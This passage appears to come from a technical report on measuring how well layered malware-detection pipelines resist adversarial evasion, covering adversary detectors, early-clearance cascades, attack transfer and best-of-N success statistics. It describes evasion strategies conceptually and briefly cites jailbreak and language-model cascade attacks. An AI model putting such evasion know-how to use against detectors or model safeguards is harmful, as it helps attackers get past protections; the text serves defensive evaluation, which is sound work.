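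where *d* is the number of features and *r* is a number below 1 that depends on the models. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, this is at least exp(−0.01), or 99%. The theorem thus promises that the search will find about 1% of the possible improvement at best. The search may well do much better than that in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it.

Even a perfect guarantee would mean only that the training had used the strongest attack on J. Evaluators would still have to measure how often that attack succeeds against the finished model.

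The original paper also tested an attack called mimicry, which uses no gradients. It makes malware resemble a benign app and checks whether the result gets past both models. With 30 benign apps to imitate, it succeeded against PAD-SMA 46% of the time, nearly three times as often as the best gradient attack. Li and colleagues openly reported this as an exception. But a better-informed attack should do at least as well as a less-informed one, so the result was a warning that the gradient attacks probably weren't working properly.

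### Would adversarial training alone do as well?

PAD-SMA combines an adversary detector with adversarial training, so the natural comparison is with a defence that has only the training:

| Defence | False-positive rate | Attack success, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN (plain classifier) | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
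| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

Against an informed attacker, AT-MaxMA does better than PAD-SMA by 13 percentage points when the attacker can change up to ten features, and by nearly 25 when the limit is 50. It also raises slightly fewer false alarms and needs only one model. PAD-SMA is ahead only when the attacker can change any number of features, and then by just two points, or 64 of the 3,104 files. A detector that 95% of attacks evade is no more useful to a customer than one that 97% evade, so AT-MaxMA looks like the better choice here.

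The result changes if the attacker doesn't know about *g*. AT-MaxMA has no hidden part for an attacker to overlook, so the attack's success rate against it stays at 96.62%, while the rate against PAD-SMA falls to 3.32%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also credit PAD-SMA with this advantage. A vendor could reasonably argue that many real attackers don't know about the detector, especially soon after it is added. But the advantage lasts only until attackers learn about the detector, and the vendor may not notice when they do.

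The ranking of defences also depends on which attack the evaluator uses, and a weak attack can put them in the wrong order as well as make them all look good. In the original paper, the strongest gradient attack on the MalScan apps succeeded 53% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 17% against PAD-SMA, which made PAD-SMA look like a large improvement. The stronger attack in the newer study removed nearly all of that advantage.

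AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA differ in the attacks used in training as well as in the detector. The table therefore shows which finished defence did better, but not how adding an adversary detector would affect AT-MaxMA. Adding one might help, and testing that would mean running the same four tests again with AT-MaxMA as *f*.

### How deferred mode changes the figures

In deferred mode, the oblivious attack succeeded 100% of the time against all five defences with adversary detectors. This result makes PAD-SMA look as bad as ICNN, even though PAD-SMA's detector caught 96.68% of the altered files and ICNN's caught only 2.09%.

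The deferred rate leaves out flagged files. For PAD-SMA, about 103 of 3,104 files got through and the detector *g* set aside the other 3,001, so the deferred rate is 103 out of 103. This correctly measures how the classifier handled the files left to it, but it makes the whole defence look weaker than it is.

Deferred mode has the opposite effect on false alarms. ICNN's false-positive rate was 3.24% in deferred mode and 10.63% in conservative mode, compared with 3.13% for the plain classifier. The deferred figure doesn't count the 5.11% of clean test files held in the queue, so on its own it understates the detector's effect on clean files.

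The original PAD paper has a subtler example from a second set of apps, in which benign apps outnumbered malicious ones by almost eight to one. When Li and colleagues let PAD-SMA's detector set aside 10% of the files instead of 1%, accuracy on the remaining files rose from 97.8% to 98.1%, but the F1 score fell from 90.8% to 79.5%. They explain that the detector set aside mainly malware and left behind the malware that looked most like benign apps. Accuracy did not reflect this because nearly all the remaining files were benign.

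A vendor could also mislead people by quoting the conservative attack figure for a product that runs in deferred mode. PAD-SMA's 3.32% would then be correct only if whoever checks the queue recognised all 3,001 flagged files as malware. If the checks missed 10% of them, about 300 more files would get through and the attack success rate would be 13%. Evaluators of a deferred product should therefore report how many files got through immediately, how many malicious and how many benign files were queued, and, if possible, how well the later analysis does on a sample of the queue.

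### How far the results apply

The study attacked only in feature space. It relies on the PAD paper's approximate method for turning feature changes into changes to an app. Li and colleagues tested that method on 100 randomly chosen apps, altering them with their strongest gradient attack and using automated random input to compare each one with its original. Of the 86 altered apps that installed, 65 behaved like the originals. The check isn't very reliable, because only 76 of 86 unaltered apps passed it. These figures suggest that the alterations broke about one working app in seven. The 94.56% would probably be somewhat lower for working malware, though not low enough to make the defence effective.

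The adaptive attacker also had the full parameters of both models. An attacker who knows that *g* exists but doesn't have its parameters should succeed less than 94.56% of the time, but probably much more than 3.32%. Mimicry gives a rough estimate for this attacker because it needs only the models' outputs. In the newer study, it succeeded against PAD-SMA 67.20% of the time, though that figure applies to attackers who can see the outputs of *f* and *g* separately.

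The apps are another weakness. They are from 2011 to 2018, and about half of them are malicious. According to the PAD paper, the collection leaves out legitimate apps that any antivirus engine flags, so the false-positive rates are probably too low. The random split also lets the models train on apps from the same years as the test apps. Wu and colleagues measured how much this can matter on their own collection. The detector Drebin was at least 91% accurate when the training and test apps came from the same year. When the test apps were four years newer, its average accuracy was 60%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. A detector that flags unusual files may suffer even more, because new software is unusual compared with old software.

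Finally, the number of test files doesn't match the stated size of the collection. A 20% share of 11,583 malicious apps would be about 2,317, but Jafari and Shameli-Sendi say they attacked all 3,104 malicious apps in the test set. The PAD paper states the same collection size and has a similar mismatch, with 3,100 malicious test apps.

The most likely explanation is that both studies used more apps than the papers report. Wu and colleagues list 15,430 malicious and 15,285 benign apps in the original collection. A fifth of the malicious apps is 3,086, and a random split could easily give 3,100 or 3,104. The published percentages also fit the larger number. ICNN's 97.91% is 3,039 out of 3,104, but no whole number of apps out of 2,317 gives that percentage, since 2,268 would be 97.89% and 2,269 97.93%.

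The attack results seem to come from 3,104 files, and the stated size of the collection is probably wrong. This makes little difference to the comparison between defences, which were all tested on the same files. It matters more to anyone repeating the study, because the full collection would provide about a third more training data than the paper describes.

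## Testing the whole pipeline

A commercial product usually has more layers than a classifier and an adversary detector. Its vendor often knows each layer's detection rate but can't calculate the product's overall detection rate from those numbers alone, because they don't show whether the layers miss the same files or whether one layer can prevent another from scanning a file at all.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

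Suppose that a static layer misses 10% of altered malicious files, a dynamic layer also misses 10%, and an alarm from either one blocks the file. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Without independence, it can be anything from 0% to 10%. Out of 1,000 files, each layer misses 100. If both miss the same 100, all of those get through, and if no file is on both lists, none does. In general, for miss rates *p* and *q*,

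max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*p*, *q*).

*Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical study of how many defences to use and how good each should be, also assumes for its main results that defences fail independently. It adds that the more dependent the failures are, the less well adding defences substitutes for improving them.

Misses tend to coincide because some files are harder than others. If 900 of the 1,000 files are easy and each layer misses 2% of them, while 100 are hard and each layer misses 82% of those, each layer still misses 100 files in total. But even if the layers make their mistakes independently within each group, about 67 hard files and less than one easy file get past both on average. The joint miss rate is 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% you get by multiplying the two layers' miss rates.

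Software engineers met this problem long ago, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Antivirus engines share some misses too. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues submitted 1,599 malware samples to the signature components of 32 products, daily for up to 30 days. Twenty-one of the products missed the hardest sample at least once. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues dropped the six worst products and calculated the joint miss rate for all 325 pairs of the other 26. Eighty pairs missed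 nothing, and 131 missed between 0.1% and 1% of submissions. A second engine generally helped, but the benefit depended on the pair, so an evaluator has to measure the combination the product uses.

Those samples date from 2008, and nobody had altered them to evade a particular pair of engines. An adaptive attacker looks for files that both layers miss, so a low joint miss rate on ordinary malware does not guarantee a low one under attack.

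### When an early layer can clear a file

The calculation above assumes that every layer gets a chance to raise an alarm. Many pipelines save time by letting an early layer declare a file benign, which ends the analysis. A malicious file that the early layer clears will evade the pipeline, even if a later layer would have detected it.

Suppose the static layer fails to flag 100 of 1,000 altered files, and the dynamic layer would catch 60 of those. If all 100 go on to the dynamic layer, 40 get through. Now suppose the static layer can clear files it scores as almost certainly benign, so that they skip the dynamic layer. If it clears 70 of the 100, including 45 that the dynamic layer would have caught, those 70 get through, along with 15 of the remaining 30 that the dynamic layer misses. The total is now 85, more than twice as many, although neither model has changed and the dynamic layer would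 still catch 60 of the 100 if tested separately.

*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes the same weakness in cascades of language models, where a model that uses little compute answers some inputs and passes the rest to a stronger one. The cascade is generally more vulnerable than its strongest model alone, and an attacker can make it more so by raising the chance that a weak stage gives the final answer. The parallel with malware detection is imperfect because the last layer of a malware pipeline often isn't the strongest. Dynamic models tend to be less accurate than static ones on ordinary files, so clearing files early can improve a pipeline's score on ordinary files while removing a second check on altered ones.

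### Thirty-seven versions of OBELISK

Ponte and colleagues measured these effects with OBELISK, the three-layer Windows pipeline they published in 2026. Its layers are, in order, signatures, a static model that estimates the probability *p* that a file is malicious, and a dynamic model that takes emulator reports as input.

In the standard version, the static model can block a file but can't clear one, so every file that it doesn't block goes to the emulator. The other versions use a setting δ (delta). The static model clears a file if *p* ≤ δ, blocks it if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and sends it to the emulator only if *p* lies in between. A larger δ therefore means that more files skip the emulator. The researchers tried twelve values, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in each of three families that differ in their training data:

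| Version | Static layer can clear files | Training files for the static layer | Training reports for the dynamic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

The smaller numbers result from filtering. OBV2 and OBV3 train the static model only on files that the signatures don't settle, and OBV3 trains the dynamic model only on files that the static model classifies with low confidence. There are 37 systems in total, one standard version and three families of twelve. The researchers set each system's final threshold to bring its false-positive rate as close to 1% as possible.

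A buyer who saw only the results on ordinary files would probably choose the heavily filtered system, OBV3 with the largest δ. It detected about 96% of the malware and was the fastest version to train, whereas the standard version, OBV1 and OBV2 each needed at least 100 hours. The standard version also took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others, because nearly every benign program had to go through the emulator.

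### Four attackers

For the attack tests, the researchers took 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers. They used published static alterations, which change a program file without changing what the program does. They prepared the altered files on a substitute or on layers extracted from OBELISK, then submitted the finished files to each complete pipeline. The four threat models differ in what the attacker has extracted:

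| Threat model | What the attacker has | What the attacker prepares files against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing from inside the pipeline | A public substitute model |
| 2 | The signatures | The signatures and the substitute |
| 3 | The static model | The static model |
| 4 | The signatures and the static model | Both of them |

The attacker in the third threat model doesn't know that the pipeline has signatures. The attackers who extract the static model get its parameters but not the thresholds, so they have to guess a reasonable threshold. No attacker has the dynamic model or tries to fool it. The fourth attacker is realistic for a product that keeps its first two layers on the user's device and runs the emulator in the cloud.

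### The worst-case detection rate

The researchers tried several sets of altered files under each threat model, so they needed a way to combine the results. They used the worst-case detection rate, which counts a malicious file as missed if any of the tested attacks gets a version of it past the whole pipeline:

worst-case detection rate = 1 − (files for which at least one attack succeeded ÷ all files attacked).

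Suppose three attacks are tried on the same set of malware files, and they evade the pipeline on 20%, 15% and 10% of them. The average detection rate is 85%. The worst-case rate, which counts a file as detected only if every attack fails on it, is 80% if the second and third attacks succeed only on files where the first also succeeds, and 55% if no file evades detection under more than one attack. The evaluator can't calculate the worst-case rate from the three success rates alone, and so has to keep the result of each attack on each file. Carlini and colleagues recommend this file-by-file count.

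The measure describes an attacker who always picks the best of the tested attacks for each file. Adding an attack can lower the rate but never raise it, so a comparison between pipelines is fair only if both face the same attacks. Comparing threat models is harder. OBELISK's first two attackers had three sets of altered files each, while the last two had six, three for each version of the static model, so some of the better-informed attackers' advantage could come from the extra attempts.

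"Worst case" is also a slightly misleading name, since it covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

### What the signatures were really detecting

In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks by the first and third attackers, who didn't know about them. Signatures stopped only about 25% of the attacks by the second and fourth, who had the signatures and avoided triggering them. Knowing the static model made little difference at this layer.

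A rough calculation suggests why the drop was so large. Signatures correctly classified about 13% of the ordinary test files. Nearly all of these must have been malware, because the only benign files the first layer could recognise were Windows system files, which the researchers had kept out of the test. Malware made up 47% of the test files before the researchers removed those that failed in the emulator, so the signatures probably recognised about 28% of the ordinary malware. This is close to the 25% they stopped when the attacker knew them. Most of the extra protection against uninformed attackers therefore seems to have come from the signatures accidentally detecting traces left by the alterations, which they no longer did once the attacker could see them.

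The 75% also doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded without signatures, since later layers might have caught the same files. To find out, the evaluator has to remove the signatures and run the attacks again.

### What the faster versions gave up

The standard version was the most robust under almost every threat model and tied for first under the third. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, at mid-range values of δ, and OBV3 was the weakest family. OBV3 was most robust at δ ≈ 0.003, where its average detection under attack was less than 10% below the standard version's.

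The heavily filtered OBV3, which had done well on ordinary files, had two weaknesses. Its static layer cleared so many files that an attacker could defeat the whole pipeline by fooling that layer alone. Its dynamic layer, trained on only 3,373 reports, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The published layer-by-layer results cover five of the 37 systems. None of the five combines the largest δ with a fully trained dynamic layer, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from early clearance and how much from the lack of training data.

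OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust when δ was around 0.003 to 0.005, so robustness didn't simply fall as δ rose, and sending more files to the emulator was not always better. One possible reason is that the false-positive rate was fixed. If a weak dynamic layer has to judge many more benign files, it needs a stricter threshold to stay within that rate, and so it misses more malware. Testing only the two extremes of δ can therefore miss the best setting.

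The attacks also slowed the pipelines down, even when they failed. Altered files took longer to process, and those that got past the first two layers needed emulation. A vendor who measures speed only on ordinary files will underestimate how much an attack slows the pipeline.

Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version where robustness matters most and users can wait several seconds for a decision. They suggest OBV1 with δ ≈ 0.003 for a vendor with plenty of computing power for training but little time per file. Where computing power is scarce for both, they recommend the heavily filtered OBV3 but warn that it is weak under attack. OBV3 seems reasonable for sorting a large archive of old files, but much less so for protecting a computer that someone is likely to attack.

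### Removing layers from SLIFER

The earlier SLIFER study did remove layers. Ponte and colleagues started with 1,000 malicious files that SLIFER's main static model detected. They prepared alterations against that model, without trying to avoid the signatures, and 388 of the altered files evaded it. They then submitted those 388 to the whole pipeline and to two reduced versions:

| Pipeline | Originals detected | Altered files detected |
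|---|---|---|
| All layers | 100% | 86% |
| Without the dynamic layer | 100% | 76% |
| Without signatures | 100% | 71% |

Removing the signatures lowered detection under attack by 15 percentage points, and removing the dynamic layer lowered it by 10. The dynamic layer had looked almost useless on ordinary malware from the same dataset, where it raised detection only from 88% to 89%. A vendor who judged it by that figure might have dropped it to save time. With all layers present, half of the successful evasions involved files that crashed the emulator. SLIFER labels such files benign by default, so a more reliable emulator might have stopped some of them.

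The 86% covers only files that had already beaten the static model. The other 612 attacks failed against that model, so SLIFER would have caught them. About 54 files therefore got through, which is 14% of those that beat the static model and roughly 5% of the original 1,000. The 5% is the attack's success rate from start to finish. In the Gmail study, too, fooling the routing layer was only part of evading the service.

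A second kind of alteration produced 469 files that evaded the static model. SLIFER detected 87% of them, so about 61 got through. Across both attacks, between about 61 and 115 of the 1,000 originals got past SLIFER in at least one version, so the worst-case detection rate is between about 88% and 94%. The published totals aren't enough to narrow that range.

These figures aren't directly comparable with OBELISK's, because SLIFER's false-positive rate on that dataset was about 6%, not 1%.

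### Signatures have no threshold to adjust

Between those two studies, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues looked more closely at signatures, which they call rules, in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025). About 2,700 public rules caught 24% of the malware from the training period and 34% of the later malware, with a false-positive rate of about 0.9%.

An operator can lower a model's false-positive rate by raising its threshold, but a rule either matches or doesn't, so it has no threshold to raise. With these rules in place, the whole system's false-positive rate can't go below 0.9%. If the vendor's limit is 1%, the model can add false alarms on only about one more benign file in a thousand. To fix this, OBELISK discarded every rule that flagged a benign training file, which left 236 rules.

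The 2025 study compared models trained on all the files with systems that combined the rules with a model trained only on the files the rules didn't settle. The combined systems generally detected more altered files. Rules that matched the original malware usually still matched the altered version, and sometimes the alteration itself triggered a rule. In some tests, detection rose as the alterations became larger.

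The combined systems in that comparison had rules and were also trained on less data, so either change could have caused the improvement in 2025. Every version of OBELISK has rules, and those trained on less data were no more robust than the standard one. The improvement therefore probably came from the rules. The attack in the 2025 study did not try to work around the rules, so its results are closest to OBELISK's 75% case. An attacker who had the rules would probably have removed much of the benefit.

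### Do attacks on one detector work on another?

Layers help most when a file that fools one of them doesn't fool the next. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested this with three very different detectors. One is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, another is a model that uses extracted features, and the third compares files with a database of known malware. The researchers altered files to evade one detector at a time and submitted them to all three. Each cell shows the detection rate before and after:

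| Detector attacked | Byte network | Feature model | Similarity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte network | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Feature model | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| Similarity matching | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

Each attack mainly weakened the detector it targeted. The starting rates vary because the alteration software could process only some of the files, and that set differed for each attack. The 100% for similarity matching is artificial because its database contained the test files. A real database would lack most new malware, so similarity matching would be a weaker backup than it appears here.

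Salman and colleagues then combined the three detectors by voting and tested them on the 606 malicious and 101 benign files that every attack could process:

| Alarms needed to flag a file | Benign files flagged | Unaltered malware detected | After attack on byte network | After attack on feature model | After attack on similarity matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 of 101 | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
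| Two | 1 of 101 | 94.4% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 54.3% |
| Three | 0 of 101 | 54.1% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% |

They recommend a majority vote, which requires alarms from two of the three detectors. It flagged only one benign file and completely resisted the attack on the feature model. But an attack on similarity matching alone cut its detection rate by 40 percentage points, because the other two detectors then both had to recognise a file, and each missed many. Requiring only one alarm avoids this problem but flags 40% of benign files, which no ordinary user would accept.

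The researchers also submitted the files to VirusTotal. A smaller share of its engines flagged the altered malware than the originals, but the share fell below half for very few files. This is useful evidence from real products that one attack rarely fools most engines. But all the attacks were designed to fool a single detector, without regard to the rest of the ensemble. An attacker who targeted several detectors together might do much better.

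Attacks transfer more easily between detectors that read files in the same way. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to copy the answers of a different type of model that used the same 30 features. Attacks prepared on the copy made the target give the wrong answer up to 52.9% of the time. That number somewhat overstates the attacks' effect, because it counts every wrong answer and the target was already wrong on about 12% of unaltered files. The attacks also changed lists of features rather than working programs. Still, the result is a reason not to treat two layers as different just because they use different kinds of model.

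The same study found that a simple attack transferred better than a more thorough one, which reached only 45.2%. The researchers think the thorough attack adapted too closely to quirks of the substitute. An evaluator who keeps only the attack that works best on the substitute may therefore discard the one that would work best on the product.

### Why transfer tests flatter a pipeline

OBELISK and SLIFER were tested only against attacks prepared on a substitute or on part of the pipeline. The attacker got no feedback from the whole system and so couldn't improve a file that failed. Such transfer tests give only an upper bound on robustness, and the true figure may be far lower. If 20% of the files get through, the worst-case detection rate is at most 80%, because a better attacker could always submit the same files.

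*REPLICANT* (2026) illustrates how large the gap can be for single classifiers. When the substitute and target used different features, files prepared on the substitute and submitted unchanged evaded the target 42.5% of the time. An attacker who could also query the target succeeded 78.8% of the time, so a transfer-only test would have missed almost half of that attacker's successes.

Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds, and they left out query attacks because of the time required. At 1,000 submissions per file, emulating all 700 files would take one emulator about 66 days, and repeating this for all 37 systems would take more than six years. That is a good reason not to run query attacks on every system, but an evaluator could run them on a single system with 50 files in under five days.

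They also argue that a stronger attacker would only reinforce their comparison between systems. That doesn't follow, because upper bounds on the systems' robustness don't determine their order. If transfer tests give one pipeline 70% and another 60%, an attacker with feedback might reduce the first to 20% and the second to 40%. The adversary detector PAD-SMA lost most of its apparent lead over adversarial training when researchers attacked both with better methods. The standard version of OBELISK may well be the most robust, since early clearance gives an attacker an obvious shortcut, but a query test on the leading versions would be much better evidence than the present ranking.

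## Measuring success when the attacker can choose among many variants

The attackers in the OBELISK tests had only a few altered versions of each malicious file. A real attacker can generate hundreds automatically, and needs only one of them to get through. A pipeline that blocks 98% of all variants may therefore still let through at least one variant of most malicious files.

Best-of-N selection means producing *N* variants of one file and keeping the one that seems most likely to evade detection. Researchers who test language models also use the term for repeated attempts to get an answer that a model should refuse, as in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). Much of the work on measuring repeated attempts comes from language model testing.

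### Three success rates for one attack

Suppose that an attacker has 100 variants of one malicious file, all of which still work, and that the pipeline would allow two of them. There are three ways to state the attack's success on this file:

- A variant picked at random evades the pipeline 2% of the time.
- At least one of the 100 variants evades it, so the attack succeeds if the attacker can try them all.
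- If the attacker can release only one variant, success depends on whether the attacker picks one of those two.

A chosen variant can evade the pipeline only if at least one of the *N* variants does, so the success rate for chosen variants can't exceed the any-of-*N* rate. But it can fall below the rate for random variants if the attacker chooses using misleading information. The worst-case detection rate used for OBELISK is an any-of-*N* measure taken over several attacks rather than several variants.

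Mixing up these rates can make one attack look much better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on a language model. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence of which attack is more effective.

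Malware studies also define "attack success rate" in different ways. *LLMalMorph* (2025) counts the share of generated variants that evade detection, whereas *PhantomCall* (2026) divides the number of evading files by the number of originals that the classifier had detected. If a test uses 50 variants of each of 100 malicious files, and the 100 variants that evade detection all come from the same ten files, the success rate is 2% per variant and 10% per original file. A customer who wants to know how much of the malware can get through needs the second figure.

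### What the attacker uses to choose

An attacker with no feedback can only pick a variant at random, while one with a substitute model can pick the variant that the substitute rates as most benign. As with any transfer attack, a low success rate may then only mean that the substitute poorly predicted the real detector's ratings.

In their own language-model tests, Chouldechova and colleagues compared choosing responses with the model that judged success and choosing them with a separate scoring model. Using the separate model lowered the success rate only modestly. But the two models had been trained in the same way on similar data, so the scoring model was an unusually good substitute for the judging model.

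An attacker who can see the pipeline's combined output for every variant can keep one that the pipeline allowed. The success rate for chosen variants then equals the rate at which at least one of *N* variants gets through, provided that the verdict stays the same until release. Microsoft's ransomware case showed that a verdict can change within minutes, so an evaluator who wants to measure success after release should submit the chosen variant again later.

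If the attacker has a fixed set of variants and can submit them all, separate scores from each layer add nothing, because the combined verdicts already show which variants get through. The scores help if the attacker can submit only some of the variants or can use the answers to produce new ones. When the attacker can produce new variants, the test measures how well the attacker searches for them as well as how well the attacker chooses among them. To measure choice alone, an evaluator can fix the variants in advance and use the same set for each kind of feedback.

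In a layered pipeline, a single variant also has to get past every layer. Ten of 100 variants might get past the classifier and 30 past the adversary detector without any getting past both. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) handles this correctly for a classifier paired with a drift detector, which selects the files that differ most from older data, usually 500 of them. Its overall success rate counts a malicious file only if the classifier labels it benign and the drift detector doesn't select it. The paper also calculates success against the classifier alone. Choosing variants by the classifier's score could produce a high success rate against the classifier but a low one overall, if the variants it scores as most benign are also the ones that differ most from older data.

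### From one attempt to many

Let *p* be the chance that one variant of a file evades the pipeline. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that *N* variants all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 2% and *N* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts give an 18% chance, and 35 are enough for a better-than-even chance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a similar example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. They warn that the formula may not describe attacks that learn from earlier attempts, or a set of items that differ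 in difficulty.

Both warnings apply to malware. A search that builds each variant on the previous one doesn't produce independent attempts. Even without such a search, *N* has to count different variants, because a detector that hasn't changed will normally give the same verdict each time it scans the same file. (A language model can give a different answer each time, so repeating a request unchanged can work there.)

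The differences between files cause more trouble, because they make it impossible to calculate the any-of-*N* rate from an average.

### Why the average misleads

The table shows four imaginary collections of malware. In each, a random variant of a random file evades the pipeline 2% of the time. The other columns give the share of original files for which at least one variant gets through:

| How the files differ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
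|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file has a 2% chance per attempt | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Chances are spread evenly from 0% to 4% | 2% | 18% | 76% | 98% |
| 10% of files have a 20% chance, the rest none | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% of files always evade, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test with one variant per file can't distinguish these collections. After 100 attempts, the share of files that get through ranges from 2% to 87%. In the third collection, the share levels off at 10%. In the last, extra attempts don't help the attacker, because every file that can evade the pipeline does so on the first attempt.

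For *M* files with chances *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the correct calculation applies the formula to each file first and then takes the average:

share of files that evade = 1 − (1/*M*) Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*.

The 87% comes from putting the average chance into the formula, and it is the highest result that any collection of files with that average could have, as long as the attempts on each file are independent. Each extra percentage point of *p* adds less than the one before, so differences between files can only lower the result.

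Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real data. The average success rate on one attempt stayed near 20% in most of the language-model settings they tried, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose in some of them. In those settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied how such averages change with more attempts. For each item, the chance of every attempt failing fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all items usually fell much more slowly, because a few very hard items kept it high. A success curve that is still rising slowly after hundreds of attempts may therefore reflect a group of difficult files on which the attack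 is gradually succeeding.

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) provides direct evidence that malware files differ in this way. It applied 11 published alteration methods to 285 malicious Windows files and counted the variants that evaded MalConv, an older neural-network detector. One method produced 288 evading variants, an average of about one per file. But 79% of the files had none, so all 288 came from about 60 files.

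That method took up to 80 steps on each file. If every step on every file had been equally and independently likely to succeed, only about 37% of the files would have had no evading variant. Some of the difference may come from the search itself, since a small change to a variant that evades the detector will often produce another that does. The 79% is still much more informative about the risk to the original files than the average of one evading variant per file.

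The share of files with no variant that evaded detection ranged from 3.5% to 99% across individual methods, and was 1.7% when Rullo combined all 11. An attacker who can switch methods may therefore succeed with files on which a single method fails. Rullo made the variants as training data and didn't check that they still worked, so these results probably overstate how often the attacks would succeed with working malware.

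### A curve for each original file

Evaluators should report a curve showing the share of original files with at least one working variant that evades detection after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts. This requires recording the result of every attempt on every file, along with the order of the attempts if the attack learns as it goes. Publishing the number of evading variants for each original also helps readers see whether a few files account for most of the successes.

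If the attack draws its variants independently, Schaeffer and colleagues give an unbiased way to estimate earlier points on the curve from one long run. For a file with *n* tested variants, of which *c* evaded the pipeline, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With two successes among 100 variants, the estimate for ten attempts is 19.1%. It is simply the share of all possible groups of ten that contain at least one of the two successes.

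The estimate can't cover more variants than were tested. Schaeffer and colleagues extended their curves by fitting a distribution to the items' chances of success on a single attempt. In simulations, this method estimated the rate of growth with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. It is still an extrapolation. A file with no successes in 100 attempts might never be able to get through, or it might have a 0.5% chance per attempt, in which case it will almost certainly get through within 1,000 attempts.

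The margin of error should reflect the number of original files. Testing 100 variants of each of 200 files gives 20,000 verdicts, but verdicts on variants of the same file tend to be the same. Treating all 20,000 as independent makes the margin far too narrow. One remedy is to resample the original files, keeping each file's variants together, and measure how much the curve changes.

Repeated attempts also magnify mistakes in the behaviour check. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about automated judges of language models, and recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection step. Suppose no working variant can evade a pipeline, but one variant in 1,000 is broken, gets through and passes the behaviour check by mistake. An evaluator who tests one variant per file would wrongly report that about 0.1% of the malware can evade the pipeline. With 100 variants per file, that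 figure would rise to almost 10%.

Some variants take seconds to make and others take hours, so two attacks can have similar curves when plotted against the number of attempts, even though one would take an afternoon and the other a month. *PhantomCall* therefore also measures how many evading files an attack produces per hour. Some products also limit or watch for repeated submissions, which can stop an attacker from making as many attempts as the curves cover.

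### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If *p* were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 1%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 attempts.

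If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance could be zero, but 300 failures are too few to rule out 63%.

Spreading the 300 attempts differently doesn't help much. If the evaluator tests one variant of each of 300 randomly chosen files, the 1% limit applies to the average chance of evasion, and the ceiling for 100 attempts is again 63%. If the evaluator tests 100 variants of each of three files and the detector catches them all, the sample is still only three files. The 95% upper limit on the share of files for which at least one of 100 variants would evade detection is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), which is also 63%. If all 300 attempts are on one file, the result provides very little evidence about other files.

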